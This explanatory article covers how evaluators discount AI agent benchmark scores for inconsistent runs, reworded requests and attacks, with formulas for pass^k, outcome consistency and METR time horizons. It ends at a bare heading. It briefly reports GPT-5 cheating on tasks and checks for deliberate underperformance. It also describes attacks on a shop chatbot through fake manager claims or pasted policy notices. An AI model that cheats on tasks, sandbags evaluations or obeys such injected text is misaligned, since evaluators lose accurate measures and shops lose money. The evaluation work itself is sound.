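# Discounting AI benchmark scores for adversarial failure, distribution shift and inconsistent results

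## What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known correct outcomes, used to measure and compare AI systems. The score is usually the share of tasks a system solved. It measures how the system did on those tasks, in that wording, with nobody trying to make it fail. A shop that wants to use the system with customers also needs to know how it performs when the same problem comes up many times, when people phrase things their own way, and when some of them try to cheat. Evaluators therefore discount the score, meaning they lower it or attach more doubt to it, to allow for these weaknesses. They have no agreed way of doing this. Even for running benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

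### From a task to a score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer service benchmark that other researchers still use. It tests agents, which are language models that can operate software tools, such as one that looks up an order or issues a refund. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. Shop policy allows only one, so the agent should book the return of the bottle to her credit card and tell her the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

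When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the single correct end state and searches the agent's messages for the two figures. The agent gets 1 for the task if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. One complete attempt at a task is a run. The raw score is the share of tasks that the system solves under the benchmark's standard conditions. When there are several runs per task, evaluators average the results within each task and then across tasks. The retail part of τ-bench has 115 tasks, so an agent that solves 92 of them has a raw score of 80%.

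Discounting cannot correct every defect in a raw score. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent still scores 1 if it breaks the shop's policy by booking the return without asking Mei Davis to confirm. Answer keys can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy rose markedly without those tasks. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, still lists unsolvable tasks among its limitations. Evaluators should fix such faults before discounting a score.

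### The same request again

An agent that handles the water bottle correctly today may not do so tomorrow. Repeatability is how reliably a system gives the same result when it runs the same task again under the same conditions. Language models choose their words partly at random, and even with that randomness turned off, rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server can alter the output. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran every task five times, even though they turned the randomness off wherever a model allowed it.

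An average score almost completely hides inconsistency between attempts. Two agents can both score 80% on 115 tasks, one by solving the same 92 every time and the other by succeeding four times in five on every task. If five customers bring the bottle request, the first agent serves all of them or none, while the second serves all five only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Researchers call the chance that all k attempts succeed pass^k.

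Real results show a milder form of this contrast. According to NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models gave more consistent results on individual table questions than on individual logic questions, but the table questions differed more from one another. Inconsistent results can also affect rankings. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports thirty runs of each configuration, with spreads that overlapped so much that comparing two systems on one run each could reverse their order.

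Rerunning a τ-bench task does not give the agent exactly the same input, because the simulated customer improvises and words the same request slightly differently each time. Some of the agent's apparent inconsistency is therefore a response to different wording.

### A different request

Distribution shift is a difference, not chosen to cause failure, between the inputs in a test and the inputs a system receives in use. A customer who asks to "send the flask back" may word her request differently from the test, but she is asking for the same thing. An agent that fails her has the problem Rabanser and colleagues illustrate with "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Both phrases make the same request, and a system that grants only one of them is hard to trust with real traffic.

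Rewording is one of the milder shifts. The shop may also rename the fields in its order database, or Mei Davis may write in Japanese, which the original τ-bench doesn't test. The extension to five other languages relied mainly on machine translation, and *J-tau* criticises the unnatural conversations that resulted. Even if the shop changes nothing, test and use differ when the customer is a human rather than a simulated user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses τ-bench as its test bed, concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones.

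What a system should do with an input can depend on how much that input differs from its training data. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a program that finds tumours in medical images. Images from another hospital's scanner are a modest shift, and the program should still classify them. A type of tumour absent from the training data is a severe shift, and the program should ideally flag the image as unfamiliar. If a benchmark counts every refusal to answer as a failure, flagging the image would lower the program's score.

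### A request that someone chose to cause failure

An adversarial input is an input somebody chose or built to make the system fail. The European Commission's *Article 15* text of the AI Act similarly refers to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". In the shop, a man who never bought a water bottle might claim to be a manager testing the refund tool, or paste an invented policy notice into the chat. He can try forty versions and keep the one that works.

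An input is adversarial if someone chose it to cause a failure, which its wording may not reveal. Suppose one strange sentence makes a shop's chatbot grant an undeserved refund. The shop loses very little if an honest customer types it once in ten thousand chats, but a fraudster who finds it can use it in every chat from then on. A low failure rate on a random sample of odd requests is therefore poor evidence about attacks, because it reflects how common such sentences are, and a fraudster needs only one. Success may also have to be defined differently, since the correct outcome of the fraudster's request is that no refund is paid.

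Evaluators often leave adversarial testing to somebody else, perhaps because the work is so different. Rabanser and colleagues cover only natural variation and accidental faults. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, puts adversarial probing outside the scope of its best-practice document. Good results on the other weaknesses don't show that a system can withstand an adversary. A Stanford team whose work CSET summarises tested more than 500 image-recognition models on five measures, including accuracy on ordinary images, on shifted images and on images that an adversary had altered. Nearly every change the team made to training improved only one measure. The main exception was starting with a model already trained on a loosely related task, which raised the overall result but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The finding is a reason to test customer-service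 agents for each weakness separately, but it can't be used to estimate the size of their losses because the models tested were image classifiers.

### Two meanings of reliability

The usual word for much of this is "reliability", and it causes trouble, because two research traditions use it for different quantities. In psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities and traits, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E. The true score is less grand than it sounds: Traub and Rowley (1991), in *Understanding Reliability*, define it as the average a person would get over many imagined retestings. If errors have no connection with true scores, then across a group of people the variances (a measure of spread) add up:

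variance of X = variance of T + variance of E

Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences among the test-takers. If the observed variance is 100, it might be 90 parts real difference and 10 parts error, for a reliability of 0.9, or 40 parts real difference and 60 parts error, for a reliability of 0.4. You can't tell which from one sitting of the test.

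Psychologists measure reliability across a group because they can't give one person the same examination fifty times. People remember questions, learn from them and get tired. The figure therefore depends on who took the test. Suppose that every agent in a comparison has a typical error of 2 points (a variance of 4) each time it takes a benchmark. If the agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability (the variance of true scores divided by the total variance) is 100/104, or 0.96. If the comparison includes only the leaders, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, reliability drops to 4/8, or 0.5, although each agent is as consistent as before. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, separate reliability coefficients, which are sensitive to the group, from the standard error of measurement (the 2 points here), which is much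 less so. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that experimenters call an effect reliable when nearly everybody shows it to a similar degree, even though that similarity makes the effect useless for ranking people.

An AI evaluator can run one agent fifty times and wipe its memory between runs, so "reliability" in AI evaluation usually means agreement between repeated runs of one system. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes this change in meaning as treating a single model's many responses as if they were a population. The older sense is still used in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which concerns language models that grade other models' work. There, a reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance is real difference in quality and 30% is measurement error. Rabanser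 and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include robustness, predictability and safety. "Repeatability" is a less ambiguous term for agreement between runs, but high repeatability doesn't by itself mean good performance, since an agent that fails the bottle return every time is perfectly repeatable.

Psychometrics also distinguishes two kinds of reliability, a distinction that carries over well to AI benchmarks. Test-retest reliability compares two sittings of the same test, while parallel-forms reliability compares two versions that should measure the same thing. Traub and Rowley report the scores of 199 eighth-grade students on two such versions of a thirty-question mathematics test, where one student fell from 27 to 16 and another rose from 5 to 16. Lee and Harris warn that the two coefficients are not interchangeable, because each reflects different sources of error.

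Running the same prompt again is a language model's equivalent of a retest, and rewording or rearranging the prompt is the equivalent of a parallel form. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of both in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They offered models a choice between a gamble worth ten tokens on average and a sure payment, and looked for the payment at which each model was indifferent between the two. Over repeated runs, that payment had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and no more than 0.034 for three other recent models. Switching between showing the choices together and showing them one at a time changed the payment by 1.46 tokens for Opus 5 and did not change it for the other three. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but on these measures a larger number means a less stable model.) Because the task has no right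 answer, these results measure how stable a model's preferences are and are little evidence of how well it would do at work. They do show that a model can be fairly steady from run to run and still shift several times as much when the presentation changes.

There is good reason to count the effect of wording as mild distribution shift, though a psychometrician might classify it as measurement error. Classical test theory assumes that errors average out to zero. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that the effects of wording on AI systems are systematic and don't average out, and that a benchmark normally contains only one phrasing of each question, often from the same few writers. Running the bottle task a thousand times with the same opening message won't show what the agent does when the message says "flask".

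### Three ways to adjust a score

An adjusted score is any figure that allows for one or more of these weaknesses. Evaluators produce adjusted scores in three ways, and the results mean different things. Suppose the steady agent, which has a raw score of 80%, solves 70% of the tasks when customers reword their requests and 40% when customers attack it.

The simplest option is to report the 70% or the 40% itself. Each is a stressed score, the share of tasks solved under a changed condition. Anyone with the same test can check it, but it doesn't measure how often customers will reword requests or attack the model.

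Another option is to keep the 80% and widen the uncertainty around it. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these exact questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. The steady agent's benchmark accuracy is certain, since it will solve the same 92 tasks again. But if the 115 tasks are treated as a sample of all the similar requests a shop might receive, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 115), or 3.7 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 73% to 87%. Narrowing that interval would require more tasks, since repeat runs of this agent add no information. Anyone who wants a single cautious number can quote the 73%. Which accuracy is reported matters in practice, because NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

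An interval shows how precisely the test estimates an average, but only for the population the evaluator had in mind. The 40% under attack is far below 73%, which doesn't contradict the interval because that population never included attacks. Jo and Wilson's objection also applies here. If the benchmark's wording happens to suit the agent, the whole interval is too high, and widening it around the same centre doesn't correct that.

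The remaining option is to apply a penalty. An evaluator might take ten points off the erratic agent's score for poor repeatability and publish 70%. That matches the steady agent's score on reworded requests, but no test would produce the erratic agent's 70%. It reflects a judgement about how much inconsistency matters, as does a composite formula that averages a success rate with a measure of consistency.

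Such a penalty can also count the same failures twice. The erratic agent's 80% score already reflects its failures, so a further deduction is justified only if inconsistency causes additional harm. It may, because two customers with the same water bottle get different answers, and Rabanser and colleagues note that inconsistent approvals and denials erode trust. But if the shop can detect a failed attempt, and the failure did no damage, the erratic agent can try again, and a second attempt raises its success rate to 96%. The steady agent fails the same 23 tasks however often it tries. So whether inconsistency deserves a deduction depends on how the shop plans to use the agent.

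## Deciding what the adjusted score is for

The same test results can support a low score, a high one or something in between. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, runs each of its tasks several times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its score is therefore about one third if a task counts only when every run succeeds, and about two thirds if one success is enough. If half the runs on the mixed tasks succeeded, its average success rate was about one half.

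All three figures are correct. A company that wants to leave the model unattended should use the one-third figure, which is similar to pass^k. Someone worried that a criminal could get the model to do something harmful just once should use the two-thirds figure, which is closer to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

### A system that acts alone

Suppose the shop lets an agent with a raw score of 80% book returns without a clerk checking them first, and 1,000 customers a day request a return. If their requests resemble those in the test, the agent will mishandle about 200 of them. If customers word their requests differently and some try to cheat, it will probably mishandle more. This score should therefore be discounted for unfamiliar and hostile inputs.

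The case for discounting inconsistency is less obvious. The steady agent and the erratic one both mishandle about 200 customers. But the shop can find out which requests the steady agent always gets wrong and send those to a clerk, whereas the erratic agent can fail any customer. Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to argue that people cope better with failures they can foresee than with rarer ones they can't. The shop benefits from predictable failures only if it reroutes the hard requests.

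### An assistant whose work a person checks

Suppose the agent only drafts each booking and a clerk approves it. A booking takes the clerk ten minutes by hand, and checking a draft takes one. If the agent is right 80% of the time, the clerk spends one minute checking every draft and ten more redoing the one in five that is wrong, for an average of three minutes per booking. The agent would still save time at any success rate above 10%. But if checking takes nine minutes, the average at 80% rises to eleven, and the clerk would be faster without the agent.

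For an assistant, then, the effort of checking its work can matter more than any discount. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants have spread widely despite their imperfect reliability because people review their output before it takes effect. This protection depends on how well people review the output. A clerk who misses one bad draft in ten lets through mistakes on 2% of all bookings, and the evaluator should worry about that 2%. A METR note on the limits of its methods puts the success rate needed to make automation worthwhile at 98% or more for tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard. Attacks need separate thought, because a forged message from a manager may fool the clerk as well as the agent.

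### Progress over time

Researchers who track progress want to know how fast underlying ability is rising. METR expresses ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, concludes that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are rising rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

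An error that affects every model alike has little effect on such a trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Errors that affect models unequally are more serious. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that when METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

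Cutting every model's score by the same fraction doesn't change the growth rate, so there is little point in doing it. A discount that varies between models does change the trend, and the chart then no longer shows capability alone. Rabanser and colleagues found that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. A chart of discounted scores would blend these two trends, and readers couldn't tell whether a change came from capability or reliability. It would be better to plot the two separately.

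### Whether a system could do something dangerous

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could break into a bank's network, and the model finds a way in on 10% of its attempts. Discounting the score for inconsistency would understate the risk, because a criminal who can make 30 independent attempts, and can recognise one that works, has a 96% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^30). The chance that all 30 succeed is practically zero, but it is irrelevant because the criminal needs only one success.

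This also applies outside crime. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives scientific breakthroughs as an example of work where any success rate above zero would be transformative and a higher rate would be a bonus.

The 96% depends on the attempts being independent. GPT-5 failed a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks on every run, and retrying those would probably have helped little. The 96% also depends on failed attempts having no consequences for the attacker. If each failed attempt alerts the bank, an erratic model may be less dangerous than one that reliably succeeds at the same kind of break-in.

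Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore look for an upper estimate, meaning the most a system could do with the best help someone might give it. Part of that help is the software that connects a model to its tools. METR tries different versions on a small set of practice tasks and corrects spurious failures before it runs the main test. The choice of software can change the result. When METR moved the same tasks from one testing system to another, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. The intervals around the two figures overlap heavily, but a task-by-task comparison found that o3 scored significantly higher on the old system. For an upper estimate, the evaluator should use the better setup, whereas the shop should use the one it is going to run.

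How hostile inputs should count also depends on the purpose of the score. A prompt that talks a model out of refusing is a failure for the company that sells the model, but it shows someone assessing the model's dangers what it can do. A score can also be too low because the model did badly on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped to establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately. The review also found many cases of cheating, which would have made the score too high.

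An upper estimate also requires tasks that the model fails, because a benchmark can't put a ceiling on the ability of a model that solves nearly all of it. Harder tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, which would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

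### Fixing the success rate instead

Rather than lowering a score, an evaluator can decide what success rate a job requires and ask how hard a task the system can manage at that rate. METR's time horizons work this way. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, using timed attempts where it has them and expert estimates where it doesn't. It then runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

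p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% the bracket equals one quarter, so the horizon shrinks by a factor of 4^(1/β). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays GPT-5's horizons from METR's report as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives about 12 hours at 50% and implies a little over one hour at 80%. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cuts GPT-5's horizon by more than four fifths and Opus 4.6's by roughly nine tenths.

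Neither number is precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. Of the 31 tasks in METR's suite that take eight hours or more, only five have measured human times. METR also doesn't estimate the 80% figure separately. Both figures come from one fitted curve with two parameters, so results at one end of the curve affect the other. METR showed this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although that is strictly better performance, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. Anyone approving a model for one-hour tasks should look at its actual results on those tasks as well as the fitted curve.

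METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Applying its formula to GPT-5's two figures gives about 29 seconds, but this extends the curve far beyond what the data can support. In its note on limitations, METR estimates that a real measurement would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, which is more than the whole suite contains. A sample that large is reasonable because a model with a true success rate of 99% still has a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks in a row. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them are broken, a perfect model scores 98%, and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero.

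METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. The trend is useful for tracking progress, but a business that needs a 99% success rate has to know the time horizon at that rate, which the trend doesn't provide.

An 80% horizon of one hour means that a model's success rate averages 80% across one-hour tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define it in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A model can reach that average by always solving four of every five tasks and never solving the fifth. Nguyen and Fithian checked how often repeated runs of one model on one task all ended the same way. If every run were independent, with a chance of success that depended only on the model and the task's length, this would happen in about 60% of the sets of runs. In METR's data, it happened in 83%. Real agents are therefore more consistent on each task than a horizon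 alone would suggest, and retrying will fix fewer failures than a buyer might hope.

A horizon also applies only to the kind of task METR measured, mostly self-contained software work with a clear right answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. They come from converting a different index into METR's units, not from METR's own measurements, and the conversion may account for some of the gap. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason to test a system on the work it will do.

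### One score, a profile or pass marks

A single score is convenient for ranking systems and charting progress, but it can hide the difference that matters to a buyer. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on that index by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. Someone who used the overall score to choose a model for writing software would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

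A profile avoids this by reporting each component separately. Rabanser and colleagues measure twelve components and also publish an average, but they advise people to examine the components that matter for their own application. But if one agent copes better with rewording and another with attacks, somebody still has to decide which matters more, and a manager who already has a favourite can pick a component on which it scores higher.

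Pass marks set a minimum for each component in advance. They suit weaknesses that accuracy can't make up for. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average for this reason, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average. They suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into real use. Pass marks also make it possible to reject every model, which a ranking doesn't. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two that top its index.

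The weakness of a pass mark is that an agent can pass or fail by chance. On a test of 115 tasks with a pass mark of 90%, an agent whose true success rate is 85% passes about one time in fifteen, and an agent at exactly 90% passes only about half the time. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could use reliability tests to justify releasing a system too early if they treat a pass as sufficient.

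Rabanser and colleagues argue that the mark should rise with an agent's autonomy, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. The shop example supports this. If the agent gets 90% of bookings right and a clerk catches nine out of ten bad ones, 1% of bookings still go through with mistakes. Without the clerk, the agent needs a 99% success rate to do as well, a level METR can't yet measure.

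The mark should depend on the harm done by mistakes that nobody catches, which usually grows with autonomy but not always. A program that sorts a shop's email into folders can work alone and be wrong one time in ten without doing much harm. A program that needs a clerk's approval to make payments can do more harm, because a clerk who approves everything gives no protection against a payment that the shop can't recover.

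Pass marks backed by a full profile are better for approving a system, because the decision is yes or no and some failures are intolerable. A single undiscounted score is more useful for tracking progress, provided it is reported alongside reliability.

### The statement to write first

Before running any test, the evaluator should write down the use, the user, the possible attacker and the cost of failure. For the returns agent, the statement might be:

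> The agent books returns and exchanges without anyone's approval. About 1,000 retail customers a day write to it in their own words. An attacker can read the published policy, open as many chats as he likes and gain up to the price of one order in each. If the agent wrongly refuses a return, the shop spends ten minutes on the phone, but if it wrongly pays a refund, the shop won't get the money back.

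From this statement, the evaluator can tell that the score should fall for rewording and for attacks, and that refunds need their own pass mark. The statement also supplies the costs and part of the mix of requests that can later serve as weights. The evaluator should write it before seeing any results, while they have no favourite to protect. If the shop later decides that a clerk will approve every booking, the evaluator should rewrite the statement and recalculate the adjusted score, even though no test result has changed.

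## Measuring whether results repeat

An evaluator measures repeatability by running every task several times under the same conditions and recording how often the result changes. This requires no new tasks or attacker, but the evaluator must define "the same conditions" carefully and decide whether variation should lower the score at all.

### Running the same test several times

Before the first run, the evaluator records the exact version of the model, its settings, instructions and tools, and its time limit, because a change in any of them can change the score. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. On three of them, the agent did best if it found and correctly operated a published specialist model. The team created 432 configurations per task by varying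 the information in the prompt, the agent's use of reasoning, the instruction to check its work, the time limit and the size of the underlying model. The information in the prompt had a larger effect than the time limit or the model's size.

The team ran each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent submitted an answer on some runs and ran out of time on others. On an RNA folding task, the figure was 72%. Anyone who ran one of those configurations only once could have concluded either that it worked or that it didn't.

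Evaluators therefore need a rule for unfinished runs. Wiedmann and colleagues left them out when they calculated outcome consistency, a measure of whether repeated runs end the same way. On a task about DNA, the result was 0.986 out of 1, although more than a third of the configurations finished only some of the time. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) counted a run that timed out as a wrong answer. Counting timeouts as wrong is the better rule for the shop, because an unfinished run leaves the customer's return unprocessed.

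The evaluator should keep the results in a grid with a row for each task and a column for each run. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, its success rate is c/n. Averaging these rates gives the raw score, but only the grid shows whether the same tasks fail in every run.

Some of the variation in the grid may come from the grader. τ-bench largely avoids this because its marking program always gives the same conversation the same mark. A language model grader may accept an answer on one reading and reject it on the next. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers at random, an agent that answers every question correctly on every run will appear to succeed five times in a row on only about 77% of the questions (0.95^5).

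Evaluators can separate the grader's inconsistency from the agent's by saving the answers and having the grader mark each one several times. If the verdict on an unchanged answer changes, the grader caused that variation. Mustahsan and colleagues list the scoring function as a source of variation, but they used a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to mark the answers, so their figures for agents' inconsistency include any inconsistency in o4-mini.

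Regrading won't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time, so a person has to check a sample of the grades. For example, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) report in *ListQA* that a language model shown a whole list of answers tends to accept it if most of the items look plausible. They instead use a program to pair each item with its closest match in the answer key, and the language model then judges one pair at a time.

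### Why results vary at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero, the model should in theory always choose the most likely token and so give the same answer every time.

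In practice the probabilities change slightly, because computers round their arithmetic and the order of the additions affects the rounding. For example, a calculator that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors, so rounding alone doesn't explain the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab, who explain that a server processes several customers' requests together and that the number of requests in the batch can change the order of the additions. An evaluator who sends the same prompt twice may get different answers because the server was handling a different number of requests each time. Fixing the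 seed, the number that starts the random draw, doesn't prevent this.

A tiny change in probability matters only where no token is a near-certain choice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible effects for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant effects for those between 0.2 and 0.8. But once one token differs, everything the model writes afterwards can differ too, and an agent that looks up the wrong order may never recover.

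The effect on scores can be large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a standard deviation in accuracy of up to 12.6 points for one small reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. The same model's standard deviations were below 2 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems, presumably because chance gains and losses cancel out over more problems. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

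Engineers can write software that makes the outputs identical whatever else is in the batch. That helps with debugging but is less useful for estimating reliability. If the shop's own server doesn't work that way, its customers will see the variation that the test removed. Even if it does, identical answers on every run may only repeat one lucky choice between two tokens the model rated almost equally likely.

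### The chance of succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, along with a way of estimating it from the grid. For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds on four runs of the bottle task out of five, there are ten possible pairs of runs and six contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, because the only group of five includes the failure. Averaging the estimates over all tasks gives the figure for the benchmark.

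The table shows pass^k for three agents with a raw score of 80% on the shop's 115 tasks. Two are the steady and erratic agents described earlier. The third mixes steady and erratic behavior, which is closer to real results.

| Agent | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always solves 92 tasks, never the other 23 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mixed: always solves 69 tasks and solves the other 46 half the time | 80% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
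| Erratic: solves every task four times in five | 80% | 64% | 33% | 17% |

When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, it solved about 61% of retail tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight attempts, was below 25%. If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been far more dependable on some tasks than on others.

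Skipping the count and raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates pass^k, as Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) point out in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. If an agent solves a task half the time, its true chance of five successes in a row is about 3%. An evaluator who runs the task five times and raises the observed rate to the fifth power will get 11% on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result more than an unlucky set lowers it.

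Counting groups avoids this bias but requires at least k runs. When k is larger than the number of runs, Tironi and colleagues first estimate how success rates are distributed across tasks, then calculate pass^k from that distribution. They tested the method by predicting results for k = 60 from five runs per task. The error, averaged over pass^60 and a related measure of at least one success, was 1.4 to 6.6 points depending on the dataset, compared with 13 to 15 points for the shortcut. They still recommend counting groups when there are enough runs.

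### Outcome consistency and its correction

An agent that always fails has a pass^k of zero, although its results repeat perfectly. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of agreement that was separate from success, so they use outcome consistency. For each task they take the observed success rate p and calculate

(2p − 1)²

and then average over the tasks. The formula makes more sense as a statement about pairs of runs. Two runs agree if both succeed or both fail, which has a probability of p² + (1 − p)². Doubling that probability and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)², so a coin flip scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. With their true success rates in the formula, the steady agent scores 1, the mixed agent 0.6 and the erratic agent 0.36.

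The project used a different formula until recently. In Princeton University's *Methodology* page, as it stood in March 2026, the score for a task was

1 − s² / (p(1 − p))

with any negative result raised to zero. Here s² is the sample variance, which is the sum of the squared distances from the average, divided by one less than the number of runs. With four successes in five, that sum is 0.8, so s² is 0.8/4, or 0.2. But p(1 − p) is only 0.16, so the ratio is 1.25 and the score is −0.25, which becomes zero. With two successes in five, s² is 0.3 and p(1 − p) is 0.24. The ratio is again 1.25, and the score is again zero.

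The old measure gave zero to any task with a mixture of successes and failures, so it was the share of tasks on which every run agreed. A task with four successes in five runs counted the same as one with two in five. The new formula gives the first 0.36 and the second 0.04.

In the final version of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting this mistake, which affected only the outcome consistency measure. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public results page, attributes the mistake to the use of sample variance, but that is only part of the explanation. Replacing s² with the plain variance of the observed runs, p(1 − p), would have made the ratio exactly 1, and every mixed result would still have scored zero. The new formula works because it also divides by 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail task can have.

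The corrected measure has a smaller flaw. With five runs, a task with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because the formula in effect compares each run with itself one time in five. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. An evaluator can remove the bias by counting agreement only between different runs. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten pairs of runs agree, so the score is 0.2 instead of 0.36.

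Mustahsan and colleagues use another measure, the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks; the rest comes from differences between runs of the same task. They ran GPT-4o 64 times on each of the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and files. GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time, with a correlation of 0.30, so about 70% of the variance came from differences between runs of the same question. GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.63.

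They conclude that developers should trust a gain in accuracy only if the correlation also rises, but that rule is too strict. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a correlation of zero because its success rate doesn't vary between tasks. Developers following the rule would reject it as a replacement for the steady agent, whose correlation is 1. Outcome consistency gives the 99% agent a sensible score of 0.96.

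### The Princeton study

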